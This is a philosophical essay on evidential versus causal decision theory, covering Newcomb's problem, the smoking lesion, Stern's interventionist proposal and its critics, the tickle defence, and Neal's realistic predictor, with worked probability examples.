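Newcomb's problem is a hard case for the proposal. The agent can regard her choice as an intervention only if she regards it as independent of her disposition, and therefore of the prediction. But she knows the predictor is usually right, and she has no reason to think she is an exception. Stern grants in *The Chances of Choices* that it can be unreasonable for her to believe she is intervening.

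Whether a predictor's occasional errors leave room for intervention depends on where the errors come from. Stern begins with a predictor who is right in every possible case. Nothing outside the graph can then influence the act, because an independent influence would sometimes make the act differ from the prediction. If the predictor is instead right 95 percent of the time, the errors might be irreducibly random, so that every choice has a 95 percent chance of matching the prediction whatever the agent does. Or the predictor might fail only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent can't act independently of the prediction in either case.

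The errors might also come from the choosers. Suppose 10 subjects in 100 have libertarian free will, the power to choose in a way that no earlier cause determines. No subject knows whether she is one of the 10. The predictor is always right about the other 90, but right about these 10 only half the time. Its record is again 95 percent, but now each subject should have a credence of 0.1 that she is intervening.

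An agent who is unsure whether she is intervening could average the two verdicts. Let q be her credence that she is intervening, and suppose that the predictor is 95 percent accurate about people who are not. If she is intervening, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. If she is not, it is worth $899,000 less. Two-boxing then has the higher average only when

q × 1,000 > (1 − q) × 899,000

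which requires q to exceed 0.9989. She would have to be almost certain that her choice is an intervention before the causal verdict prevailed.

Stern rejects this simple average because an agent can fail to intervene in more than one way. Suppose Moriah suspects that her plan comes from an obsession with Halloween, which also tends to get children ostracised. Her decision is then evidence that she will be ostracised, but still not evidence about her iron levels. The simple average would count both correlations. Stern proposes that she instead condition on her intention within each causal model she considers possible, where the models can differ in what causes the intention. In the smoking lesion, this has the awkward result that an agent who suspects that the gene influences her intention has some reason to abstain. Stern accepts this, although he acknowledges that almost everyone else thinks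 she should smoke.

Stern sets out a bolder reply on two-boxers' behalf. On this reply, a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors under consideration, and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. If the agent is nearly certain that she is not intervening, she should be nearly certain that she is not making a genuine choice. But she should still choose only for the case in which she is intervening, so she takes both boxes however small q is, as long as it isn't zero.

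In his earlier work, Stern rejected this reply and agreed with the philosopher Michael Dummett, who had answered a similar argument in 1986. Dummett imagines himself in front of the boxes, unable to decide. He might despair at the thought that the psychologist already knows what he will do, but that thought wouldn't help him decide or excuse him from deciding. The only freedom he needs is that he will do whatever he decides to do. As long as he doesn't know what he will do, deciding rules out a possibility that was open as far as he knew. He thinks he would be a fool to ignore the high probability that taking both boxes will bring him only $1,000.

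Dummett's argument is the stronger one, at least for the agent Newcomb described. She has every reason to trust the predictor, so the advice in the reply about genuine choices applies only to a situation she thinks she is almost certainly not in. If the predictor is perfect, the reply contains no advice for her at all. Two-boxers can consistently define choice in this demanding way, but one-boxers have no reason to adopt the definition.

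### Finding an intervention

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the words "intervene" and "do" make the proposal seem to assume less than it does. In everyday speech, anyone with a real choice can intervene on what she does. But an intervention in a causal model is an influence on the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the graph, and there may be no such influence.

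A small change to the previous section's example shows this. There, the predictor always read the agent's disposition correctly, and one agent in ten acted against it. Suppose instead that every agent follows her disposition and the predictor misreads one agent in ten. The predictor is still right 90 percent of the time, and the EDT values do not change. But the disposition now fully determines the choice, so there is no intervention to condition on.

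Schwarz holds that this agent has a real choice. She lacks libertarian free will, but it is controversial whether humans have it and even whether the idea makes sense. He adds that almost nobody believes robots have it, yet they face decisions, and many people are interested in decision theory because they want to program artificial agents.

Even when the act has an independent cause, it may be the wrong kind of cause. Suppose some agents act against their dispositions because random electromagnetic fluctuations in their muscles move their hands. Such a fluctuation meets the technical definition of an intervention, since it causes the act and is independent of the disposition. Evaluating one-boxing by conditioning on the intervention would therefore mean asking what to expect if a muscle twitch made the agent take one box. The agent does not control these twitches, and they do not respond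 to her beliefs or desires.

The proposal thus needs an event that is independent of whatever the predictor relies on and is also the agent's own decision. Stern builds both conditions into his account by requiring the agent to believe that the intention she forms by deliberating is among the independent causes of her act. The conditions are hard to meet together, because a decision that reflects her character is her own but depends on something a good predictor would study. A twitch avoids that dependence but is not her decision.

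### How the correlation comes back

Schwarz's remaining objection applies even if suitable interventions are available. It develops a point of Stern's about agents who know the causal graph but not the probabilities. Consider an agent who is certain of this graph:

intervention → smoking ← gene → cancer

She divides her credence equally between two hypotheses about the objective probabilities, or chances. On H1, she has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of getting cancer. On H2, both chances are 0.1. For simplicity, we assume that she will intervene to abstain if she does not intervene to smoke. On each hypothesis, the intervention and cancer are independent, as the Causal Markov condition requires.

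Before she decides, her credence in cancer is

P(cancer) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Her credence that she will intervene to smoke is also 0.5, by the same sum. Intervening to smoke is much more likely on H1 than on H2, so it is evidence for H1:

P(H1 | intervene to smoke) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9

Her credence in H2 falls to 0.1. The new credence in cancer is therefore

P(cancer | intervene to smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

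If she intervenes to abstain, the two hypotheses swap places, and her credence in cancer falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

With the utilities used earlier, +1 for smoking and −10 for cancer, intervening to smoke has an expected utility of 1 − 8.2 = −7.2, and intervening to abstain has one of −1.8. Under the rule, she should therefore abstain, even though she is certain that smoking does not cause cancer. This is the evidential verdict, although she treats her options as interventions, which was supposed to guarantee the causal verdict.

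The intervention is no evidence about cancer for someone who knows which hypothesis is true. For someone who is unsure, it is evidence about which hypothesis is true, and therefore about cancer. Stern compares this to a case with two meteorologists, one of whom is right about the chances of rain in New Orleans and of bad air in Shanghai. The pessimist puts both chances at 0.8, the optimist puts both at 0.4, and both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts them equally starts with a credence of 0.6 in bad air. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, her credence that the pessimist is right should rise to two thirds, and her credence in bad air in Shanghai to about 0.67. She can make this inference even if she is certain that the weather in one city has no causal connection with the air in the other.

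Stern concludes that the Causal Markov condition restricts the chances an agent can take seriously but does not directly restrict her credences. Glymour and Meek mentioned a version of the problem, but Stern thinks they may not have appreciated its importance.

One could object that a hidden common cause links New Orleans and Shanghai, but the example works equally well with events that are even less connected, such as rain in New Orleans and a European victory in the next World Cup. One could also deny that the agent should average the forecasts. Jiji Zhang, Teddy Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu suggest that she keep a set of separate probability distributions, with the events independent in each. Stern agrees that this is sometimes permissible but denies that it is required. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, a credence of 0.75 in heads seems reasonable, and it comes from the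 same kind of averaging.

Schwarz's agent has the peculiar belief that the chance of her own decision and the chance of cancer are either both high or both low, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Most agents who face the smoking lesion need not believe this. But the proposal was meant to show that the causal verdict follows from the decision's position in the graph, and a single coherent exception is enough to refute that claim.

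### Averaging over causal models

Stern's first repair is a rule he calls "interventionist decision theory". Schwarz writes it as

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [ Σ P(O | do(A) and K) × u(O) ]

where each K is a causal model, consisting of a graph and a set of chances, and the inner sum runs over the outcomes O. The agent first works out what the intervention is worth in each model, then averages the results using her present credences in the models. Any evidence that her choice would provide about which model is true drops out. In the example above, the probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both options. Smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −5, so she smokes.

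This is Lewis and Skyrms's formula with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Stern thinks the models improve on Lewis's version because Lewis's hypotheses specify everything relevant about how outcomes depend on the agent's acts, which is more than a human mind can hold. A causal model only has to include the variables that matter to the decision and their common causes. The agent also doesn't need a theory of counterfactuals to reason from a causal model.

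The new rule does not maximise conditional expected utility, so evidential and causal theorists disagree about the rule of choice after all. This undoes the reconciliation that made the original proposal attractive. The new rule also needs interventions. Stern stresses that the causal verdict still rests on "a substantial thesis about the nature of choice", namely that an agent who makes a genuine choice must represent herself as intervening.

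Schwarz objected that a rule of this kind is made causal twice, first by using unconditional credences in the models and again by replacing acts with interventions. He argued that the unconditional credences are enough. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can consider two models with the same graph, one in which the opaque box certainly contains the million and one in which it is certainly empty. Within each model, taking one box is no evidence about the contents, so the agent can condition on the ordinary act and still find that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. If he is right, interventions are redundant, and it doesn't matter whether they are available or under the agent's control.

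He largely withdrew this claim after a conversation with Stern. Schwarz explains in *IDT again* that such models break the Minimality Condition, a standard rule of causal modelling. The rule forbids superfluous arrows, which are arrows that could be removed with the graph still satisfying the Causal Markov condition. If the box is certain to be full whatever the predictor forecast, the arrow from the forecast to the contents is superfluous.

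Schwarz considers keeping the arrow by saying that the contents depend on the forecast even in the model where the box is certainly full. But then one-boxing would make a one-boxing forecast more probable, and therefore the million too. To prevent this, he would have to stipulate that the forecast is evidence about the choice but the choice is not evidence about the forecast. Ordinary conditional probabilities don't work that way, and the stipulation would build the causal verdict into the probabilities by assumption.

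With orthodox models, an agent who knows the predictor's accuracy therefore has a single model of Newcomb's problem, in which the contents of the box are still a matter of chance. Averaging over one model changes nothing, so interventions are needed after all. The two devices remove different correlations:

| The agent conditions on | Does she average over models? | Does a common cause of act and outcome affect the verdict? | Does evidence about which model is true affect it? |
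|---|---|---|---|
| The act | No | Yes | Yes |
| The intervention | No | No | Yes |
| The act | Yes | Yes | No |
| The intervention | Yes | No | No |

Only the combination in the bottom row always gives the causal verdict when the agent has no exotic evidence, and it presupposes that the choice is an intervention. Schwarz doubts that a Newcomb agent's choice is one, because she should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides. He became more sceptical about using causal models in decision theory as a result. Lewis's own dependency hypotheses avoid this problem because they can state what is in the box without having to satisfy the Minimality Condition.

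### Equal chances

Stern's later repair, in *The Chances of Choices*, keeps Glymour and Meek's rule and changes the account of choice instead. In Schwarz's example, intervening to smoke was evidence for H1 because the hypotheses disagreed about how likely the agent was to do it. If they agree, the evidence disappears. Let c be the chance, on both hypotheses, that she will intervene to smoke. Then

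P(H1 | intervene to smoke) = (c × 0.5) / (c × 0.5 + c × 0.5) = 0.5

The c cancels as long as it isn't zero. Her credence in cancer is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as before she decided. Stern proves more generally that if two events are independent on every candidate hypothesis, and one of the events has the same chance on all of them, the events remain independent when the agent averages over the hypotheses.

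Whether near-agreement is enough depends on what is at stake. In the table, the chances of cancer stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and only the chance that the agent will intervene to smoke varies.

| Chance of intervening to smoke on H1 and H2 | Credence in cancer if she intervenes to smoke | Credence in cancer if she intervenes to abstain | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | Abstain |
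| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Abstain |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.46 | Smoke |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Smoke |

Glymour and Meek's definition of an intervention treats the agent as not actually intervening and her possible interventions as merely hypothetical. Every intervention then has a chance of zero on every hypothesis, so the hypotheses agree on its chance. But an ordinary conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero. Stern objects that securing agreement this way abandons the ordinary conditional probabilities that EDT uses, and with them the shared rule.

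He considers two constraints that would make the chances agree. One, "Chance Transparency", says that a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain what her chance of taking each option is. It extends to chances the view, held by some philosophers of action, that people know what they are about to do without observing themselves. A drawback is that an agent who is unsure how likely she is to give in to a cigarette would not be making a genuine choice about it. Transparency also does not guarantee the causal verdict when the agent has exotic evidence.

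"Chance Indifference" is stricter, requiring that all the options have the same chance (0.5 each if there are two). The rationale is that a choice isn't fully the agent's own if the chances already favor one option. Stern uses this constraint to extend the causal verdict to agents with exotic evidence. But people usually come to a decision with leanings from their upbringing, genes and personality, and under this constraint none of those decisions is genuine. Stern concedes that the view may be naive. He says that rejecting it could be the start of "a novel argument against causal-decision-theoretic recommendations" from within the interventionist approach, but he doesn't commit to accepting or rejecting it.

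Neither constraint addresses the worry that an intervention may be unavailable or may be a mere twitch, because both assume that the agent's choice is an intervention. In Newcomb's problem, indifference also limits how many people can be making genuine choices. A genuine choice would be independent of the prediction and equally likely to go either way, so the predictor would be right about it only half the time. Even if the predictor is always right about everyone else, 90 percent accuracy overall means that at most one chooser in five is making a genuine choice. At 99 percent accuracy, at most one in fifty is.

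## What agents know about themselves, and when the correlation disappears

Treating a choice as an intervention cuts an arrow in the causal graph, which removes the choice's correlation with a gene or a disposition. The correlation can also disappear without cutting any arrows, if the agent knows enough about herself. In the smoking lesion, the cancer rates of 0.41 for smokers and 0.14 for abstainers apply to a stranger about whom we know only whether she smokes. An agent knows much more than that about herself, and EDT evaluates each act by her own credences, conditional on the act and everything she knows, so a strong correlation in the population may be no guide for her. As Neal notes, the philosopher Ellery Eells distinguished in 1981 between beliefs about a randomly selected person and beliefs about the particular person who is deciding.

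### The tickle defence

Suppose the gene in the lesion story leads people to smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and in no other way. The graph then has an extra variable:

smoking ← urge ← gene → cancer

The "tickle defence" of EDT uses this variable to argue that an evidential agent would smoke too.

1. The gene makes people smoke only by giving them the urge.
2. The agent can tell whether she has the urge.
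3. Among people who have the urge, carriers of the gene are no more likely to smoke than anyone else. The same is true among people who lack it.
4. Once the agent has noticed whether she has the urge, smoking is therefore no further evidence about the gene, or about cancer.
5. She enjoys smoking, so EDT recommends it.

Stern names Eells and Huw Price as prominent defenders of this strategy. In the graph, the urge is the middle variable of a chain, so knowing about it blocks the only path between smoking and cancer. The agent's knowledge of her urge has the same effect as a researcher holding a variable fixed when analyzing survey data.

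We can show this by splitting up the earlier figures. Suppose nine in ten carriers have the urge, compared with one in ten non-carriers, and seven-eighths of people with the urge smoke, compared with one-eighth of those without it. Influences unrelated to the gene, such as the company people keep, account for the exceptions. In a population of 2,000, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Smoke | Abstain | Cancer rate among smokers | Cancer rate among abstainers |
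|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the urge | 875 | 125 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| People without the urge | 125 | 875 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Smokers as a whole still get cancer at a rate of 0.41 and abstainers at a rate of 0.14, because most smokers have the urge and most abstainers don't. But neither rate applies to an agent who has noticed her urge. Noticing it raises her probability of cancer to 0.455, and that probability is the same whether or not she smokes. If smoking is worth +1 and cancer −10, the evidential value of smoking is −3.55 and that of abstaining is −4.55.

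The name comes from a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, retells. If an agent felt a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million was in the box, her choice would tell her nothing more about the contents. Real agents feel no such tickle, but Eells thought a rational agent always has a substitute, the "metatickle", which is a proposition that describes her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the consequence. Write C for the common cause and T for the metatickle. Then

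P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Independence is symmetric, so for an agent who knows T the act is no evidence about C. The act was evidence about the state S (here, the million) only through C, and therefore

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one under EDT as well as CDT.

Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He held that people act on the credences and desires they have at the end of deliberation, and that the act provides no information beyond those attitudes. Huttegger objects that neither philosopher explained how the agent comes to know these attitudes, and proposes that she learns them by deliberating. As she leans towards taking one box, she becomes more confident of getting the million, which changes how she values the two acts and therefore what she expects to do. Huttegger gives models of this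 process in which EDT and CDT end up agreeing about Newcomb's problem, though he allows that they can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective. Khan shows that extending the agreement to problems in which leaning towards either act makes the other look better requires questionable further assumptions.

### Where self-knowledge runs out

The tickle defence depends on what the gene does and on what the agent can notice, and critics have questioned both. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that bypasses desire and affects whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), replied that the agent's real options would then be trying to smoke and not trying, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this reply in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion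 of the book's fourth chapter.

Schwarz is more worried about the assumption that agents know their own desires. According to decision theory, an agent should choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do this reliably without knowing what they are. Ahmed suggested that deliberating would reveal the desire to smoke, since someone who decides to smoke becomes confident that she will. Schwarz replies that this comes too late, because smoking is still bad news while she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, and by the time she is certain, she has already decided.

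Schwarz constructs a case to show what can go wrong. The gene causes a desire to smoke so overwhelming that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has a weak desire at most. The agent has only a weak desire and no gene, but she doesn't know this. Because every carrier smokes, abstaining would give her the excellent news that she lacks the gene, so EDT recommends it. CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, although he can see nothing wrong with it.

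The tickle defence can work even if self-knowledge is imperfect. In the numerical example above, suppose the agent's impression of whether she has the urge is right 95 percent of the time. If she seems to have the urge, her probability of cancer is about 0.45 if she smokes and 0.36 if she abstains. The difference is just under the 0.1 at which abstaining becomes worthwhile, so EDT favours smoking. If her impressions are right only 90 percent of the time, the difference grows to 0.15 and EDT favours abstaining. How well she must know herself depends on the stakes. In Newcomb's problem, she would have to know herself almost perfectly, because a difference of 0.001 is enough for EDT to favour taking one box.

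Stern describes a predictor whose forecast remains correlated with an agent's choice even if she knows her inclinations perfectly. This predictor bases the forecast on both which way people lean and whether they follow through. An agent who notices that she leans towards one box still doesn't know whether she will change her mind. Changing her mind would be evidence that the predictor foresaw it.

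A common cause might also affect which decision rule people use. Eells dismissed this possibility because he thought a rational agent would expect whatever made her rational, such as her training, to overwhelm that influence. Ahmed dismissed it because a smoking gene would presumably raise smoking rates even among people who had never heard of the correlation with cancer, and those people's decisions don't depend on the difference between EDT and CDT. Neal answers with a story in which everybody knows about the correlation, knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and has an equally strong desire to smoke. The lesion makes people more likely to use a rule such as CDT. No urge reveals the lesion beforehand, so a woman who decides to smoke learns something bad about her health by deciding. Neal also points out that the long dispute over Newcomb's problem is good evidence against Eells's assumption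 that rational people have all settled on the right decision rule.

Ahmed himself explains well why such correlations can survive introspection, in discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that problem each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose the two share a chancy way of reasoning. Even if one of them knew her own beliefs, desires and passing inclinations, she could not tell from them where her reasoning would end. She can find that out only by deciding, so her decision remains evidence about the other's.

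### Could anyone face a true Newcomb problem?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it, and he denies that realistic decisions meet this condition. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, explains the position and relates it to the tickle defence. Before choosing, a person can gather all the readily available information about what the predictor forecast. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so both theories tell her to take the extra money. The usual candidates for real Newcomb problems include voters, whose voting is evidence that like-minded people are voting too, and Calvinists, whose resisting temptation is evidence that God chose them for heaven long ago. Bermúdez accepts that people face these decisions but denies that the two theories disagree about them. According to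 Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, another review of the same collection, Bermúdez claims that an ideal agent cannot face a Newcomb problem.

Others have doubted the problem for different reasons. Slezak (2013) reports in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* that Jeffrey eventually stopped regarding Newcomb problems as genuine decisions and compared them to Escher's impossible staircase. Ahmed called the original version science fiction.

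Schwarz thinks it would be fairly easy to put somebody in the required state of mind, since she only has to believe that someone has predicted her choice. In his version, the agent has just swallowed a pill that stops her forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter tells her that she took the same pill and faced the same two boxes yesterday, and that the opaque box contains money only if she took one box then. She has also watched other people go through the procedure on successive days, and the predictions were correct each time. Schwarz expects many people to have a credence above 0.8 that the experimenter is telling the truth.

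In a similar experiment in 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65 percent of them took one box. The program did not exist, but the researchers later found a simple rule based on those answers that would have identified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Neal, who describes the experiment, warns that these figures are probably too high because the researchers chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

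Bermúdez ended his argument with a challenge to produce a fully described decision problem and a convincing explanation of how a rational person could have the conditional probabilities that make EDT and CDT disagree. Neal offered both in August 2026.

### Predicting from categories

Neal's answer starts from a condition on what participants know. Let B stand for everything a participant knows, including private facts about her upbringing and how her deliberation is going. Then her credences must satisfy

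P(prediction correct | one box, B) = P(prediction correct | both boxes, B) = R

where R is the predictor's overall accuracy. A good record with other people is not enough. She must also have no reason to think that the record misrepresents her own case.

A game show in *The philosopher's paradox*, a 2019 paper by Viger, Hefer and Viger, fails this test. The oracle Cassandra predicts correctly 99 percent of the time. A single parent takes one box and wins the million. A graduate student in philosophy then mentions that Cassandra asked her only about her studies, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. The scene makes fun of her, but Neal points out that she could have worked out before choosing that the opaque box was empty, so taking only that box would have won her nothing. She knew that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes and that Cassandra knew nothing about her except her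 studies.

One could try to repair the example by making her a former military intelligence officer who has just begun her studies and doesn't know what other philosophy students do. But she might then decide that she is unlike them, and that Cassandra's success with them has no bearing on her.

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, their height and their brain volume, and uses the rate of one-boxing in each category. In his simplest example, 80 percent of people are in a category where 5 percent take one box, and 20 percent are in a category where 55 percent do. Among 1,000 people, the large category contains 40 one-boxers and 760 two-boxers, and the small one contains 110 one-boxers and 90 two-boxers. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice in a category, it correctly predicts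 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, it forecasts one-boxing for everybody in the small category and for a random 13.9 percent of the large one. It then correctly predicts 77.0 percent of each group. In another example, with three categories, the highest accuracy it can achieve equally for both groups is 70.7 percent. Both figures are far above the 50.05 percent at which EDT begins to favour one box.

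To learn the rates, the predictor has to deceive people. It tells a sample of them that it can already predict with accuracy R, shows them fake evidence, and records what they do. If their choices turn out not to be that predictable, it tries again on new people with a lower R, until the accuracy it advertises is one it can deliver. Later participants then hold a true belief on good evidence. Neal admits that nobody is likely to carry this out, but none of it requires new technology. (He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require a simulation of the participant's thoughts, and in that case he would take one box.)

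Whether participants can apply R to themselves depends on what they know about the categories. The table gives Neal's results for two categories and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.7. I stands only for the participant's knowledge in each row, and the 0.9 in the last row is illustrative.

| What the participant knows (I) | Credence in the million given one box and I | Credence in the million given both boxes and I | EDT recommends |
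|---|---|---|---|
| Not which category she is in | 0.700 | 0.300 | One box |
| Her category, which contains half the population | 0.700 | 0.300 | One box |
| Her category, which contains a fifth of the population | 0.631 | 0.369 | One box |
| The same, and she expects two-boxing to be common, especially in the other category | 0.769 | 0.713 | One box |
| Her category, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 90 percent of it | 0.900 | 0.900 | Both boxes |

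In the first two rows her knowledge gives her no reason to treat herself as special, so Neal's condition holds exactly, but it fails in the other three. The theories can still conflict when the condition fails. By Lewis's test, EDT favours one box whenever the two credences differ by more than 0.001, so it still does in the fourth row, where they differ by 0.056. The conflict disappears only in the last row, where the participant is in the same position as the philosophy student.

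Neal considers private knowledge the greatest threat to his condition. A participant who gets a headache while deliberating, or thinks of an argument that seems unusually clever, may wonder whether the statistics still apply to her. In one of his examples, a participant who knows she has a trait found in only a fifth of people should lower her credence that the prediction is correct from 0.7 to 0.562, which is still high enough for EDT to favour one box. The predictor can also keep its categories secret, so she cannot tell whether her oddities set her apart.

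This answers Bermúdez's challenge for careful but fallible people, who do not know in advance what they will conclude. It is a weaker reply to the claim about ideal agents that Spencer attributes to Bermúdez. Neal's predictor works only if people in the population disagree about what to do, and Neal accepts that perfectly rational participants would all choose alike. An agent who already knew what rationality required, and knew that she would do it, would learn nothing from her own choice.

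### The impersonal problem

Neal uses a simpler problem to argue that participants should take both boxes. Here the predictor makes one forecast for the whole population. It puts the million in everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take both. Participants know the size of the majority, say 80 percent, but not which choice it favours.

A participant who considers herself typical should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority. If she begins with a credence of 0.5 in each possibility, then

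P(million | one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, her credence that the million is in the box, given that she two-boxes, is 0.2. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing is worth $201,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, as always.

In this version, one-boxers cannot argue that they end up richer than two-boxers, because either everyone in the population finds the million or nobody does, and two-boxers leave with $1,000 more in both cases. Neal then asks what could connect a participant's choice with the majority's. If she lives in Toronto, it might be the climate, genes that many residents share, or a book that sold well there. If she knew the details, she would do better to take both boxes, whatever the connection was. He concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know them, just as she should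 smoke in the lesion problem.

An evidentialist can still compare participants across many populations, half with one-boxing majorities and half with two-boxing ones. One-boxers then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Defenders of two-boxing usually object that these two groups did not have the same opportunities. Spencer reports Ahmed's answer that two agents have the same opportunities if, as far as each can tell from her own intentions, the same outcomes are open. Spencer replies that we could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them about their prospects. Someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 also seems better placed than someone choosing between nothing and $1,000, whatever either believes.

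In his better reply, Ahmed rejects the inference from what an agent should do when she knows the cause to what she should do when she doesn't. He was answering the philosopher John Pollock, who imagined a gene test that would reveal the basis of the prediction. Pollock thought it uncontroversial that the agent should take both boxes after seeing the result, whatever it is, and inferred that she should also take both without the test. Ahmed objects that she faces a different problem before the test, because her act is then still a sign of what is in the box. Assuming that this makes no difference amounts to assuming that EDT is false. The same objection applies to Neal's argument, because conditioning on the act changes the probabilities of the causes he generalises over.

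Neal responds that if a common cause affects people's decision rules, EDT would have an agent pay to learn whether she has the lesion and then smoke regardless of the result, which he finds clearly irrational. Whether EDT recommends this depends on the utilities. Suppose the cancer rates are the same as before and getting tested is not itself evidence of the lesion. Abstaining untested is then worth −1.4. If smoking is worth +2, taking the test and then smoking is worth −0.75 before the fee, so the agent would pay up to 0.65 for the test. If smoking is worth +1, as before, taking the test and then smoking is worth −1.75, so she would refuse even a free test and abstain, much as the evidential agent in Skyrms's example paid not to learn what was in the box.

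## Evidence about the results of one's own choice

In each Newcomb problem so far, the act and the outcome had a common cause. Stern's new Newcomb problems involve common effects instead, like the food poisoning that made Fiona's lunch evidence about her dinner. The hardest ones arise when an agent has exotic evidence, which is evidence about something her own choice affects. She may then find her choice correlated with things it doesn't influence, even if she treats it as an intervention.

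### Two genes for shortness

Muggsy lives on a planet where two genes make people short. One of them also disposes people to smoke, and the other disposes them to get lung cancer. Smoking has no effect on cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short, but not which gene he has. He would find smoking unpleasant and would hate to get cancer. The graph is

smoking ← smoking gene → shortness ← cancer gene → cancer

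If Muggsy abstains, he is less likely to have the smoking gene, so it is more likely that the cancer gene made him short. Abstaining is therefore evidence that he will get cancer.

As an illustration, suppose that each gene has a probability of 0.1 and that people are short if and only if they have at least one of them. Suppose also that the smoking gene raises the probability of smoking from 0.2 to 0.8, and the cancer gene raises the probability of cancer from 0.05 to 0.5. Given that he is short, Muggsy's credence that he has the cancer gene is 0.53. This credence is 0.80 conditional on his abstaining and 0.27 conditional on his smoking. His risk of cancer is then 0.41 if he abstains and 0.17 if he smokes. If smoking is worth −1 to him and cancer −10, abstaining has an evidential value of −4.1 and smoking −2.7. EDT therefore favours taking up a habit he dislikes, while CDT favours abstaining,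 since smoking would not change his genes.

Treating the act as an intervention gives the causal verdict. The path from the intervention to cancer runs through two common effects:

intervention → smoking ← smoking gene → shortness ← cancer gene → cancer

Muggsy knows that he is short, which opens the path at shortness. But he does not yet know whether he will smoke, so the path remains blocked at smoking. His risk of cancer is 0.29 whichever intervention he makes, so abstaining is better by 1, the displeasure of smoking.

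### The underweight baby

Muggsy's height is not exotic evidence, because nothing he decides now can affect it. The usual examples of exotic evidence involve foreknowledge, which Gallow defines in *Decision and foreknowledge* as knowledge caused by the future events it is about. It might come from a time traveller, a crystal ball or an oracle who perceives the future as other people remember the past. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter is not foreknowledge in this sense, because the future snow did not cause the belief.

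One of Stern's examples uses a real statistical pattern. Among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked are less likely to die in infancy than those whose mothers did not. This is because the other causes of low birth weight tend to be more dangerous than smoking, not because smoking protects the babies. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman, who would find smoking slightly unpleasant, that her baby will have a low birth weight. The question is whether she should start smoking.

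Suppose a baby is underweight if and only if its mother smokes or it has a certain genetic defect. The defect has probability 0.1. Before hearing from the oracle, the woman has a credence of 0.3 that she will smoke, and she considers this independent of the defect. Her credence that the baby will be underweight is therefore 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. To evaluate an act, she has to set the act and condition on the oracle's report, and the result depends on which she does first.

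If she sets the act first, the probabilities of the defect are

P(defect | underweight) after do(abstain) = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1

P(defect | underweight) after do(smoke) = 0.1 / 1 = 0.1

If smoking is ruled out, only the defect could make the baby underweight, so the report that the baby is underweight proves that it has the defect. The report is no evidence of the defect if smoking is certain, because the baby would then be underweight anyway.

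If she conditions first, she gets

P(defect | underweight) = 0.1 / 0.37 = 0.27

An intervention on smoking leaves the probability of the defect at 0.27, whether she smokes or abstains, because smoking has no effect on the baby's genes.

The order matters because the intervention changes how probable the evidence is. The probability that the baby will be underweight is 0.37 at the start, but 1 if an intervention makes the woman smoke and 0.1 if it makes her abstain. Setting the act first means interpreting the report separately for each act, whereas conditioning first means interpreting it once, while she is still unsure what she will do. Gallow proves that the two orders give the same result if the evidence concerns only things the act does not affect. In Muggsy's case, for example, the probability of being short is 0.19 before and after any intervention on smoking.

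Both results are odd. Setting the act first gives the woman a strong reason to smoke, since smoking lowers the probability of the defect from 1 to 0.1, even though she knows that smoking cannot remove a genetic defect. She therefore reaches an evidential verdict despite treating her choice as an intervention.

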